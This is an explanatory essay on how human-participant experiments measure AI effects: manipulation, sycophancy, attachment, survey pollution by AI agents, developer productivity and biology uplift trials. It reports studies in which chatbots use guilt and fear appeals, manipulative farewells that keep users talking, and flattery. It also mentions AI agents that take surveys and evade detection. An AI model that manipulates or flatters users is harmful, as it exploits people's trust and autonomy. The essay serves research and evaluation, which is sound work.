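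If these rates also hold for the five manipulative apps, between 4% and 9% of their conversations contain a manipulative farewell. In the live experiment, such a message added about 40 seconds on average, with each tactic weighted by how often the apps used it. Multiplying the two gives an average of about two to three and a half extra seconds per conversation.

That is far smaller than the sixfold increase in time for the most effective message, but both figures can be right. The sixfold increase applies only to people who say goodbye and receive that particular reply, while the average also includes people who close the app without saying goodbye. The average also hides differences between users. In the longest conversations, more than half of users said goodbye, so the most engaged people would see these messages most often.

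Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often a model manipulates and how well it persuades. Their experiments had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For one group, the prompt also told the model to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear. For another, the prompt gave the goal but told the model not to deceive. The control group read cards that argued for one side.

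In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the AI was prompted to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Each participant received at least five replies. If replies were independent, a participant would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one tactic in five replies when the AI was prompted to use them, and a 37% chance when it wasn't. Tactics probably cluster in some conversations, which would make both chances lower.

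Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's policy views or willingness to sign a petition, and both were more effective than the cards. The explicitly manipulative version did better on one of four measures in finance and one in health. Most of the persuasion in the policy conversations therefore seems to have come from something other than the extra manipulation, perhaps ordinary arguments, so counting manipulative phrases alone would be a poor way for a company to measure influence.

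Akbulut and colleagues also found that people who received appeals to fear or guilt changed their minds less often. This doesn't show that such appeals backfire, because the study didn't randomize who received them. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The 8.8% figure is also not Gemini's rate in everyday use, because even the milder prompt gave the model a hidden goal. Measuring the everyday rate would require a sample of ordinary conversations.

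The strength of a behavior matters as well as its frequency. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied strength like the dose of a drug. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that made it seek a personal relationship with the user, for example by claiming to have feelings. They made five versions of the model by adding different amounts of this pattern, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (extremely warm). In a pre-registered trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

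Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a setting of 0.5, not at the strongest dose. A researcher who tested only the strongest dose and assumed that half the dose has half the effect would have underestimated the effect of the moderate dose.

Kirk and colleagues also estimated where real products fall on this scale. They had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models to 100 test prompts, and placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. Readers can use this figure to look up the effect at a realistic point on the scale. The figure might differ in long conversations, but few other experiments with a steered model report anything comparable.

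The effect of each conversation also changed with repetition. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was four points. Sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. A single session would have overstated the appeal of a warm AI and missed much of the attachment.

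### AI models in place of participants

Researchers also do the opposite and use AI models to simulate users. In their abstract, De Freitas and colleagues describe the messages they sent to real companion apps as "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation except for the goodbye, which the researchers supplied.

Simulating participants can change how the AI under test behaves. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants and found higher rates of manipulation than with people, under both prompts. The 37.4% rate for companion apps could be inaccurate for the same reason.

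Simulated users are often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a customer. The simulated users were more cooperative, wrote in a more uniform style and showed little realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

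The bias can run for or against the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing which model played the user shifted the success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

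Some social scientists go further and have models answer the questions in an experiment in place of people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one comparison covering 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found with people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Some of those may be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. Even so, a method that finds effects this often is of little use for checking whether a chatbot is harmless.

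Hullman and colleagues draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions for treating a model's answers as if they came from people. The first is that the model was not trained on the kind of scenario the researchers want to study. A model trained on accounts of a famous experiment may repeat its result but fail to predict the result of a new one. Companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models, so researchers would need either a model with public training data or scenarios written after the model's training ended.

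The other condition is that replacing people's answers with the model's leaves the estimated effect unchanged. A model can predict answers accurately and still fail this condition. Suppose people's willingness to apologize averages 4.5 after flattery and 5.0 without it. A model that predicts 4.3 and 5.2 is off by only 0.2 points each time, and its errors cancel out overall, but it changes the estimated effect from −0.5 to −0.9. Researchers can't rule out such errors without collecting the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

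A safer approach is to use the model's answers to adjust a human sample. One version of the calculation is:

adjusted average = human average − w × (model's average for the same people − model's average for a larger group)

The weight w depends on how well the model predicts people's answers. Suppose 200 people's answers average 4.8, and w is 1. The model predicts an average of 5.1 for them and 5.0 for 10,000 similar people. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more high scorers than the larger group, so the adjusted average is 4.8 − 0.1 = 4.7. If the model always predicts a point too high, the error cancels because it appears in both predicted averages. The 200 people and the larger group must come from the same population, and the model must not have trained on the 200 people's answers.

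The gains in precision so far are modest. When Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, the result was as precise as one from a sample of at most 11,275 people.

Hullman and colleagues see a role for simulation in exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of many designs to test with people. But small effects are a problem even in exploratory work. In a set of simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Many of the effects of flattery in live conversations are also small, so researchers who use simulation to choose designs might discard the ones that most need testing with people.

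## Do the results hold for other people, newer models and repeated studies?

An experiment covers only the people who signed up, the model they used and the months in which they used it. In summer 2025, Paskov and colleagues asked 16 practitioners what makes experiments on AI assistance hard to run and interpret. Fourteen worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company, so their answers may miss problems that arise elsewhere. The interviews also can't measure how much error each problem causes.

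Some of the problems threaten an experiment's internal validity by distorting the estimate, and others threaten its external validity by limiting the estimate's reach.

| Problem | Can it distort the estimate? | Does it limit the estimate's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Students stand in for attackers | No | Yes |
| Participants differ in skill with AI | Only through an unlucky draw | Yes |
| Participants know which group they are in | Yes | Yes |
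| The model changes during the study | Yes, if people get different versions at the same time | Yes |
| The control group uses AI anyway | Yes, usually by shrinking it | Yes |

Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists or criminal hackers, so they recruit students and professionals instead. One practitioner studied law students because practicing lawyers were too expensive. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect on the participants, but real attackers may have different motives and resources, and could take a different route. One practitioner warned that finding no benefit on the route a study tested doesn't rule out a benefit on others.

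Skill with AI also varies widely. The interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little from a chatbot, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Paskov and colleagues say uneven skill could make a study's estimate less accurate and less applicable outside the study. The first problem seems minor in a randomized experiment, because random assignment balances skill across groups on average. The second is more serious for safety decisions, because people will keep getting better at using a model after its release.

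Participants know whether they have a chatbot, whereas a drug trial can give its control group a placebo. Those with AI may work harder because they expect to succeed, and those without it may get discouraged. Paskov and colleagues write that researchers must decide whether to treat such expectations as an error or as part of realistic AI use. The second view makes sense for the AI group, because real users also know that they have AI. It is less convincing for the control group, because people who work without AI in ordinary life haven't just been randomly denied it. Experiments that compare two versions of a chatbot largely avoid the problem, because everyone gets an AI.

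Models can change without notice. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity study found that a model had been willing to run code and install software but later refused more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Suppose a model raises success by 10 percentage points before an update and by 2 points after it, and half of the participants take part before the update and half after. The average gain in the trial would be 6 points, which is correct for the whole trial but not for either version.

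### Control groups that use AI anyway

One practitioner expected more cheating in AI experiments than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. If everyone who uses AI gains equally from it, then:

measured gain = (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI) × gain from using AI

If using AI raises success by 20 points, and 90% of the AI group and 25% of the control group use it, the measured gain is only (0.90 − 0.25) × 20, or 13 points. This makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. Researchers who know both shares can divide 13 by 0.65 to recover the 20 points, but control participants who break the rules rarely volunteer that information.

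Even control participants who don't cheat now use some AI, because search engines and everyday software include it. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with a rising baseline could hide a large total change. For example, if successive models raise novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, 15% and then 20%, each adds only 5 points over its predecessor, but the last adds 15 points over the original tools.

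### Participants who answer with AI

Many experiments on chatbots recruit people online, where researchers can't see who is typing. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) coined the term "LLM Pollution" for language models' involvement in tasks meant to measure human responses. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three forms. In the first, a person asks a chatbot for help with some answers. In the second, a person gives an AI agent the link and lets it complete the survey. In the third, an agent keeps its own account on a platform and takes surveys with no person involved, which is much harder to do undetected.

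Estimates of how often AI agents take surveys differ. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed detection tests on seven platforms, while people verified in person failed 2.4% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives the failure rates for three platforms: 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

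Some of the failures are false alarms. If the tests catch every agent, and people online fail as often as those tested in person, the share of agents on Prolific is:

(6 − 2.4) ÷ (100 − 2.4) = 3.7%

It would be lower still if people taking surveys at home are more careless than people being watched.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a pre-registered study of 5,200 respondents, found fewer agents. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform, and the flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study, employs its lead author and built the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the tool caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a pilot and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed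 by people. With so few human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. The pilot also can't show how well the tool would detect agents designed to evade it.

The political scientist Sean Westwood, who built such an agent, objects that outsiders can't check Prolific's tool. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, object that Westwood hasn't released his code. Until independent researchers can test both the tool and the agent, the safest conclusion is that MTurk has a serious problem and Prolific a much smaller one, since the two sets of measurements agree on that.

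Most of the results on flattery would largely hold if a small share of participants were agents. In the live-chat experiment, flattery lowered people's willingness to repair a relationship by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 7. If 4% of the participants had been agents that ignored the treatment, the true drop among people would have been 0.51. Agents might instead react more strongly than people, but a rating can move by at most six points, so agents making up 4% of participants could account for at most 0.24 points of the drop. If 40% had been agents, as on MTurk, they could have accounted for all of it.

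Participants who consult a chatbot are probably a bigger problem than agents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) reports that nearly one third of participants in paid, text-heavy online tasks say they use language models. If a third of the control group secretly uses AI and everyone in the treatment group uses it, the measured benefit of AI falls to two thirds of its true size. This matters less when participants only rate how they feel.

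Paid participants can also use AI to appear eligible. *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about using chatbots for mental health, in which one man admitted after nearly 25 minutes that he hardly used them. He explained that people give ChatGPT the study's description and rehearse the answers it suggests. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, but people could use the same method to get into experiments that screen for a particular experience, such as a recent quarrel.

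A planned trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) will test what discourages AI use by randomly varying pay, technical barriers and penalties among about 3,000 people on Prolific. The registration contains no results yet.

### How often findings survive a second look

Kelly and colleagues distinguish three ways to check a finding. Researchers can run the same analysis on the same data (reproducibility), run a different analysis on the same data (robustness), or test the same question with new data (replicability). A finding can pass one check and fail another. Reproducibility checks catch plain mistakes. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require shared data and code contain non-trivial coding errors.

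*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports that 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) held up when tested with new evidence. Counted by paper, about 40% of replications found no significant effect, and about 10% found a significant effect that contradicted the original. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of 13 definitions of success was used.

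The replications' median effect was only about 42% as large as the originals'. The typical replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect of the original size, but only about 50% power to detect one 42% as large. Some of the replications with null results therefore probably missed real effects that the original studies had exaggerated.

The second project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five researchers independently reanalyze the original data. The reanalyses came within 0.05 Cohen's d of the original effect 34% of the time, and within 0.20 57% of the time. More of the reanalyses (74%) reached the original conclusion, while 24% had a null or inconclusive result and 2% reached the opposite conclusion.

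A margin of 0.20 is wide for research on chatbots, where many effects are about that size. In the three-week trial of flattery, the effect on whom people would ask for advice was d = 0.19, so a reanalysis that found no effect would still fall within the margin. Pre-registration can't guarantee that other reasonable analyses would give a similar result.

Both projects drew on papers that predate modern chatbots, so their replication rates are only a rough guide to newer experiments. Pre-registration and larger samples should make the newer results more likely to replicate, but the experiments are harder to repeat because models change rapidly.

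### Repeating a study after its model has gone

No replication is exact. The replication project gives the example of a 2009 political experiment that showed Americans something about President Obama. Researchers repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, presidents or leaders in general.

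Experiments with AI raise the same question about the model. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, researchers can keep a copy. They can use most commercial models only through the company's servers, and once the company withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can run it. Researchers then have to decide what to repeat.

| What researchers repeat | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
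|---|---|---|
| The procedure, with the same model version | Prompt, model and measures | The first result was partly luck, or people have changed |
| The procedure, with a newer model | Prompt and measures | Either of these, or the newer model follows the prompt differently |
| The question, with a newer model | The AI's behavior and the measures | The first result was partly luck, people have changed, or something else about the newer model matters |

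The prompt instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable. A newer model might follow it less readily and point out the user's faults. Participants would then receive less flattery, so if the effect on apologies disappeared, that would not refute the claim that flattery makes people less willing to apologize. To test the claim again, researchers would adjust the prompt until the newer model endorsed users about as often as GPT-4o had, before recruiting participants.

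Companies also need to know how the newer model behaves without a special prompt, which researchers can check without participants. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one their participants had used. In tasks where the AI's first reply was more supportive, the AI did less to bring people with opposite leanings together. A benchmark of replies can therefore suggest whether an old result still applies. But this assumes that people respond the same way to the same behavior from any model, and the researchers did not randomize the differences between tasks.

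### METR's two trials of software developers

METR's experiments with programmers are a good example of what happens when researchers repeat a question a few months later. For the first, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The effect is:

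S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

The trial had several of the weaknesses that practitioners describe. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor, the study's main AI tool, before, though they received some training. They knew when they were allowed to use AI, and they timed themselves. When they were not allowed to use it, they could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI. The result still has value, but it applies to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with the AI of early 2025. One participant warned at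 the time, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 report, METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
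| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically significant, so the second trial alone can't confirm that AI saved these programmers any time. But if the first two estimates in the table are treated as independent, a test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is some evidence that AI had become more useful to these programmers. Using only the ten people who took part in both trials would make the comparison better.

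METR calls the new data unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The participant who warned against citing the first result had also held back such tasks in the first trial.

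Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer submits only the five unaffected tasks and one of the others, the saving across those six is 8%. Assigning the submitted tasks by coin flip still gives a fair estimate for those tasks, but they no longer represent the programmer's work.

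Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

The second trial can't show whether the first one was right, because the tools, the pay, the choice of tasks and most of the participants were different by late 2025. Researchers couldn't repeat the first trial even with the tools of early 2025, because the programmers have since learned to work with agents. The first estimate is still the best evidence about that earlier period, though it is a poor guide to programmers today.

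Asking programmers to estimate AI's effect on their speed avoids having to recruit people to work without AI, but the estimates may be unreliable, because programmers in the first trial misjudged that effect. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers of 2025 had been. METR does not appear to have published a later trial that could test the threefold figure.

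### Has anyone repeated the sycophancy and persuasion experiments?

No independent team appears to have published a direct repeat of the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The closest follow-ups have some of the same authors and address different questions. In the trial of warning labels by Ibrahim and colleagues, every participant talked to the flattering AI, so it could not retest the original effect. The three-week trial compared a flattering AI with a neutral one but measured different outcomes.

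The most informative independent test is the one by Conlon and Schwardmann, which they pre-registered. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one prompted to be more sycophantic. If U is the average choice of people who leaned towards a higher number and D the average choice of those who leaned towards a lower one, the effect of AI on the gap between them is:

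(U − D with AI) − (U − D without AI)

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the gap to grow. In separate analyses of each task, with a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, the gap shrank in ten tasks and grew in one. Chance alone would produce about three such results among 30 tasks, split between the two directions.

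This contradicts the original finding less than it may seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, and had no group without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's more similar comparison, between their two chatbots, gave a result in the same direction. The more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people together (p < 0.001), although the gap between people who used it was still not significantly different from the gap without AI. Flattery can therefore make a chatbot's advice worse even if people who get that advice end up less attached to their first view than people who get none.

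The experiments also covered very different decisions. An ordinary chatbot can supply useful facts about an investment, and in tasks with a correct answer it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. It has much less information about a quarrel when only one side has described it. A smaller gap between people's choices is also not always an improvement. When people decide how much to give away, their choices may become more similar simply because they all heard the same AI.

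The results on what users want are harder to reconcile. Participants in the earlier experiments preferred the flattering AI, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already flatter about as much as people like. The tasks could also explain the difference, since people may want support after a quarrel and information before an investment.

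More than one team has found support for the general finding on political persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann cite five other papers as evidence that people can engineer AI to persuade. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, conversations with Gemini changed policy views more than written cards did. But these studies differ in topics, models and comparisons, so they can't confirm the more detailed results from the study of 19 models, such as the small benefit of giving the AI personal information about the user.

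## How could AI companies use these experiments in their decisions?

Few AI companies report trials with human participants when they release a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven developers and lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and another also used Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

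Vaccaro and colleagues looked further back and found eight company studies of harmful tasks: five by Anthropic, two by Meta and one by OpenAI. Four of the eight don't give a sample size, and only OpenAI published its data. Where possible, Vaccaro and colleagues express the results as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. In Anthropic's first weapons-planning trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was 2.1 and statistically significant. A later Anthropic report gives a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant, for the same model on the same kind of task. The groups had only about ten people each, so chance alone could explain the change.

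Companies have also helped run larger experiments that weren't tied to a release. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran the manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day. They pre-registered the trial, obtained ethics approval, and randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT.

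### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more detail than most. In its virology trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

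With groups of six and 12, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more (Cohen's d). The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those written with only the internet, so the effect was probably large. The comparison between the two models is less certain. Anthropic does not mention random assignment or pre-registration in its account of the trial.

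Anthropic set a threshold of 1.8 critical errors, below which it would have considered the average for people using Mythos Preview notable. They averaged 4.3. But this threshold ignores the control group. If biologists with only the internet had averaged 1.5 errors, a group with AI could have crossed the threshold without any help from the model. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols as an agent, and these averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

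The card's other biology trial had no control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped them. The experts could only guess, because they had no plans written by similar people without AI to compare against.

Later cards rely even more on such judgments. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released about five months later, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams included experts in plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. This suggests that AI can replace some expertise, but five teams are too few to measure how much. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

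*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the trials for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model. They may be right, but the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Randomly assigning a few teams to work without the model would test the claim directly.

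Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know which result would have changed it.

### What the law requires

No law appears to require companies to run randomized experiments with people. Paskov and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and that laws in California and New York require companies to report safety evaluations publicly. A company can meet these requirements with benchmarks and expert testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, mentions human uplift studies as one of several possible methods.

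Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set thresholds, for example by requiring a review when AI improves people's performance on a dangerous task by more than a stated ratio. This would give companies a reason to run trials, but also a reason to choose tasks on which AI helps little. Regulators would therefore need to specify the tasks as well as the threshold.

### Starting with the decision

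A company could begin by writing down the decision it has to make and the result that would change it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to offer a new model's biology help to everyone or only to laboratories it has vetted. It decides that a gain of 10 percentage points in novices' success at laboratory work would be unacceptable. Before the trial, it registers this rule:

release to everyone only if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the gain is below 10 points

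As with any equivalence test, a trial that is too small will usually fail, and the company will then have to restrict access.

The rule determines the sample size. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the Boston trial, and AI makes no difference, the company needs about 76 people per group for an 80% chance of passing (80% power). Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety trials, which would require about 133 people per group. If AI adds 5 percentage points, which the company considers acceptable, an 80% chance of passing requires about 400 people per group, because the true effect is closer to the limit. A company that expects a modest effect therefore has to pay for a larger trial or accept a high risk of restricting its model unnecessarily.

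The threshold also has to be reachable on the trial's scoring scale. In the Mythos Preview virology trial, the control group scored 0.27 out of 1 on average, so even perfect protocols would have scored only 3.7 times as high. No result in that trial could have shown a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a company.

Choosing the margin is a judgment about risk that can't be settled by statistics. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking experts and decision-makers before the study what different results would mean, and registering their answers. The forecasters who predicted the Boston result did something similar for a repeat of that trial.

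If the plan describes a dangerous task, the company can register it under embargo. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry in which independent experts review the methods before anyone collects data. Before Anthropic ran its attack-planning trial, such a reviewer could have pointed out that the design had no control group, so that the company could add one.

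Some releases don't need a new trial. Anthropic says it may skip trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable if the company has already said which results would change the assessment. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the trial because it was unnecessary or because it was inconvenient.

### Freezing the model and handing over the grading

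Outside researchers often can't stop a model from changing during a study, but the company that owns it can. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee a fixed version for the whole study and name each version of the model and its surrounding system. Naming the system as well as the model matters because a new safety filter or search tool can change what participants are able to do even if the model stays the same.

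Freezing a version also means the results may not apply to the released model, because the company usually keeps training the model while the trial runs. Anthropic tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview with human participants and used automated tests to check that the released version had comparable abilities. This is probably the best available shortcut, but companies run trials partly because automated tests have shortcomings. A company could strengthen the check by having some participants repeat part of the task with the final version.

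The company also has to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards. Anthropic removes them for these trials, so the results show what people could do if the safeguards failed. A trial of the public version would show what ordinary users can do, and comparing the two would show how much the safeguards help. If the company tests only the public version and finds no effect, it won't know whether the model itself is harmless or the safeguards are working.

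People outside the company should assign participants to groups and grade the results, and the graders shouldn't know who had AI. Anthropic has often hired outside graders, so outside grading is already practical. But graders can often recognize AI-written text, so blinding works less well for written plans than for cells in a dish. Having an editor rewrite every plan in the same style would help, as long as the editor didn't correct mistakes.

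### Publication rights and the transparency scale

Some trials stay secret for commercial or security reasons, and published accounts often leave out basic details. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that system cards don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project.

Another practitioner said that researchers can secure the right to publish by contract. Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power, since a researcher who needs a company's model, money or permission is in a weak position to demand that right. The two sides should therefore sign the contract before the study, when the company doesn't yet know whether it will like the result. The contract could let the company remove dangerous laboratory details, but not the sample size, the main result or the fact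 that the study took place. It could also set a fixed deadline, so that a security review couldn't delay publication forever.

Kelly and colleagues propose a four-level scale for judging how open a study is. The stronger the claim researchers want to make, the higher the level they should reach.

| Level | What it requires | What a company would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Researchers report whether they followed each open-science practice, and how | State in the system card whether it registered the trial and randomly assigned participants |
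| 2. Sharing | Researchers make the plan, data and code available | Publish them, apart from dangerous details |
| 3. Verification | An independent party checks that the materials are complete and the code gives the reported results | Have an auditor compare the registered plan with the system card |
| 4. Repeatability | Others rerun the analysis, try different analyses and repeat the study with new data | Give another team the frozen model and the task |

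The first three levels build on one another, while the fourth combines the separate checks of reproducibility, robustness and replicability.

A system card that doesn't mention pre-registration doesn't meet even the first level, which requires researchers to say whether they registered the study. Companies could fix this by adding one sentence. The second level is harder to meet in weapons research, because the most useful data may be the most dangerous. The third level builds on the second, so under a strict reading, a secret but carefully audited trial would get the same low rating as one that nobody had checked.

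Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which the public would see the design and main results, while auditors with security clearance would see everything. Readers would still have to trust the auditors, but that is better than having to trust only the company. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their framework improves research.

### What trials cost and how long they take

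The $1.9 million Boston trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, far longer than the days or weeks a company usually has before a release. The model announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out about ten weeks after its predecessor. At that pace, a company would release about five models in the time one such trial takes.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than finding skilled people. Righetti, who helped run the trial, estimates in his essay for METR that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, $2.9 million. Researchers can reuse a benchmark, but Righetti notes that models now beat most new ones within months. He thinks the scarcest resource is people who can design laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and keep 153 participants on schedule. He has some stake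 in that conclusion because he hopes Active Site will run more trials.

Companies can share the cost of these trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped fund the Boston trial. Several companies could also test their models in one trial with a single control group. With 76 people per group, three separate two-group trials would need 456 participants, while a joint trial with three AI groups and one control group would need 304.

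Pooled funding also reduces conflicts of interest, because no single company can cancel a study when the early results look bad. But all the funders would benefit from a finding that AI is harmless, so they shouldn't choose the tasks or the margin. Government institutes have less to gain from a reassuring result, and the UK's AI Security Institute already runs studies of novices.

### Running trials between releases

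Righetti proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps every six months, alongside the quick tests that companies run on each model. The trials would show how well the quick tests predict what people can do.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a statistical model for this, in which each weight β comes from earlier trials:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

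A company would calculate the prediction for each new model and run another trial only if the prediction crossed a threshold or an occasional check was due.

This would take years to become reliable. Two trials a year, each testing one model, would produce six results in three years. That is too few to estimate more than one or two weights, and each result would have a wide margin of error. Testing four models in each trial would produce 24 results in the same period, though the models would need to differ enough for the comparison to be informative.

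The benchmarks would also have to distinguish between models. Anthropic reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Opus 5. But on an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5. A formula based on such scores would mostly reflect noise. It would also become outdated as people got better at using AI, because the same score might then mean a larger effect. The first few trials would be more useful for identifying which benchmarks to drop.

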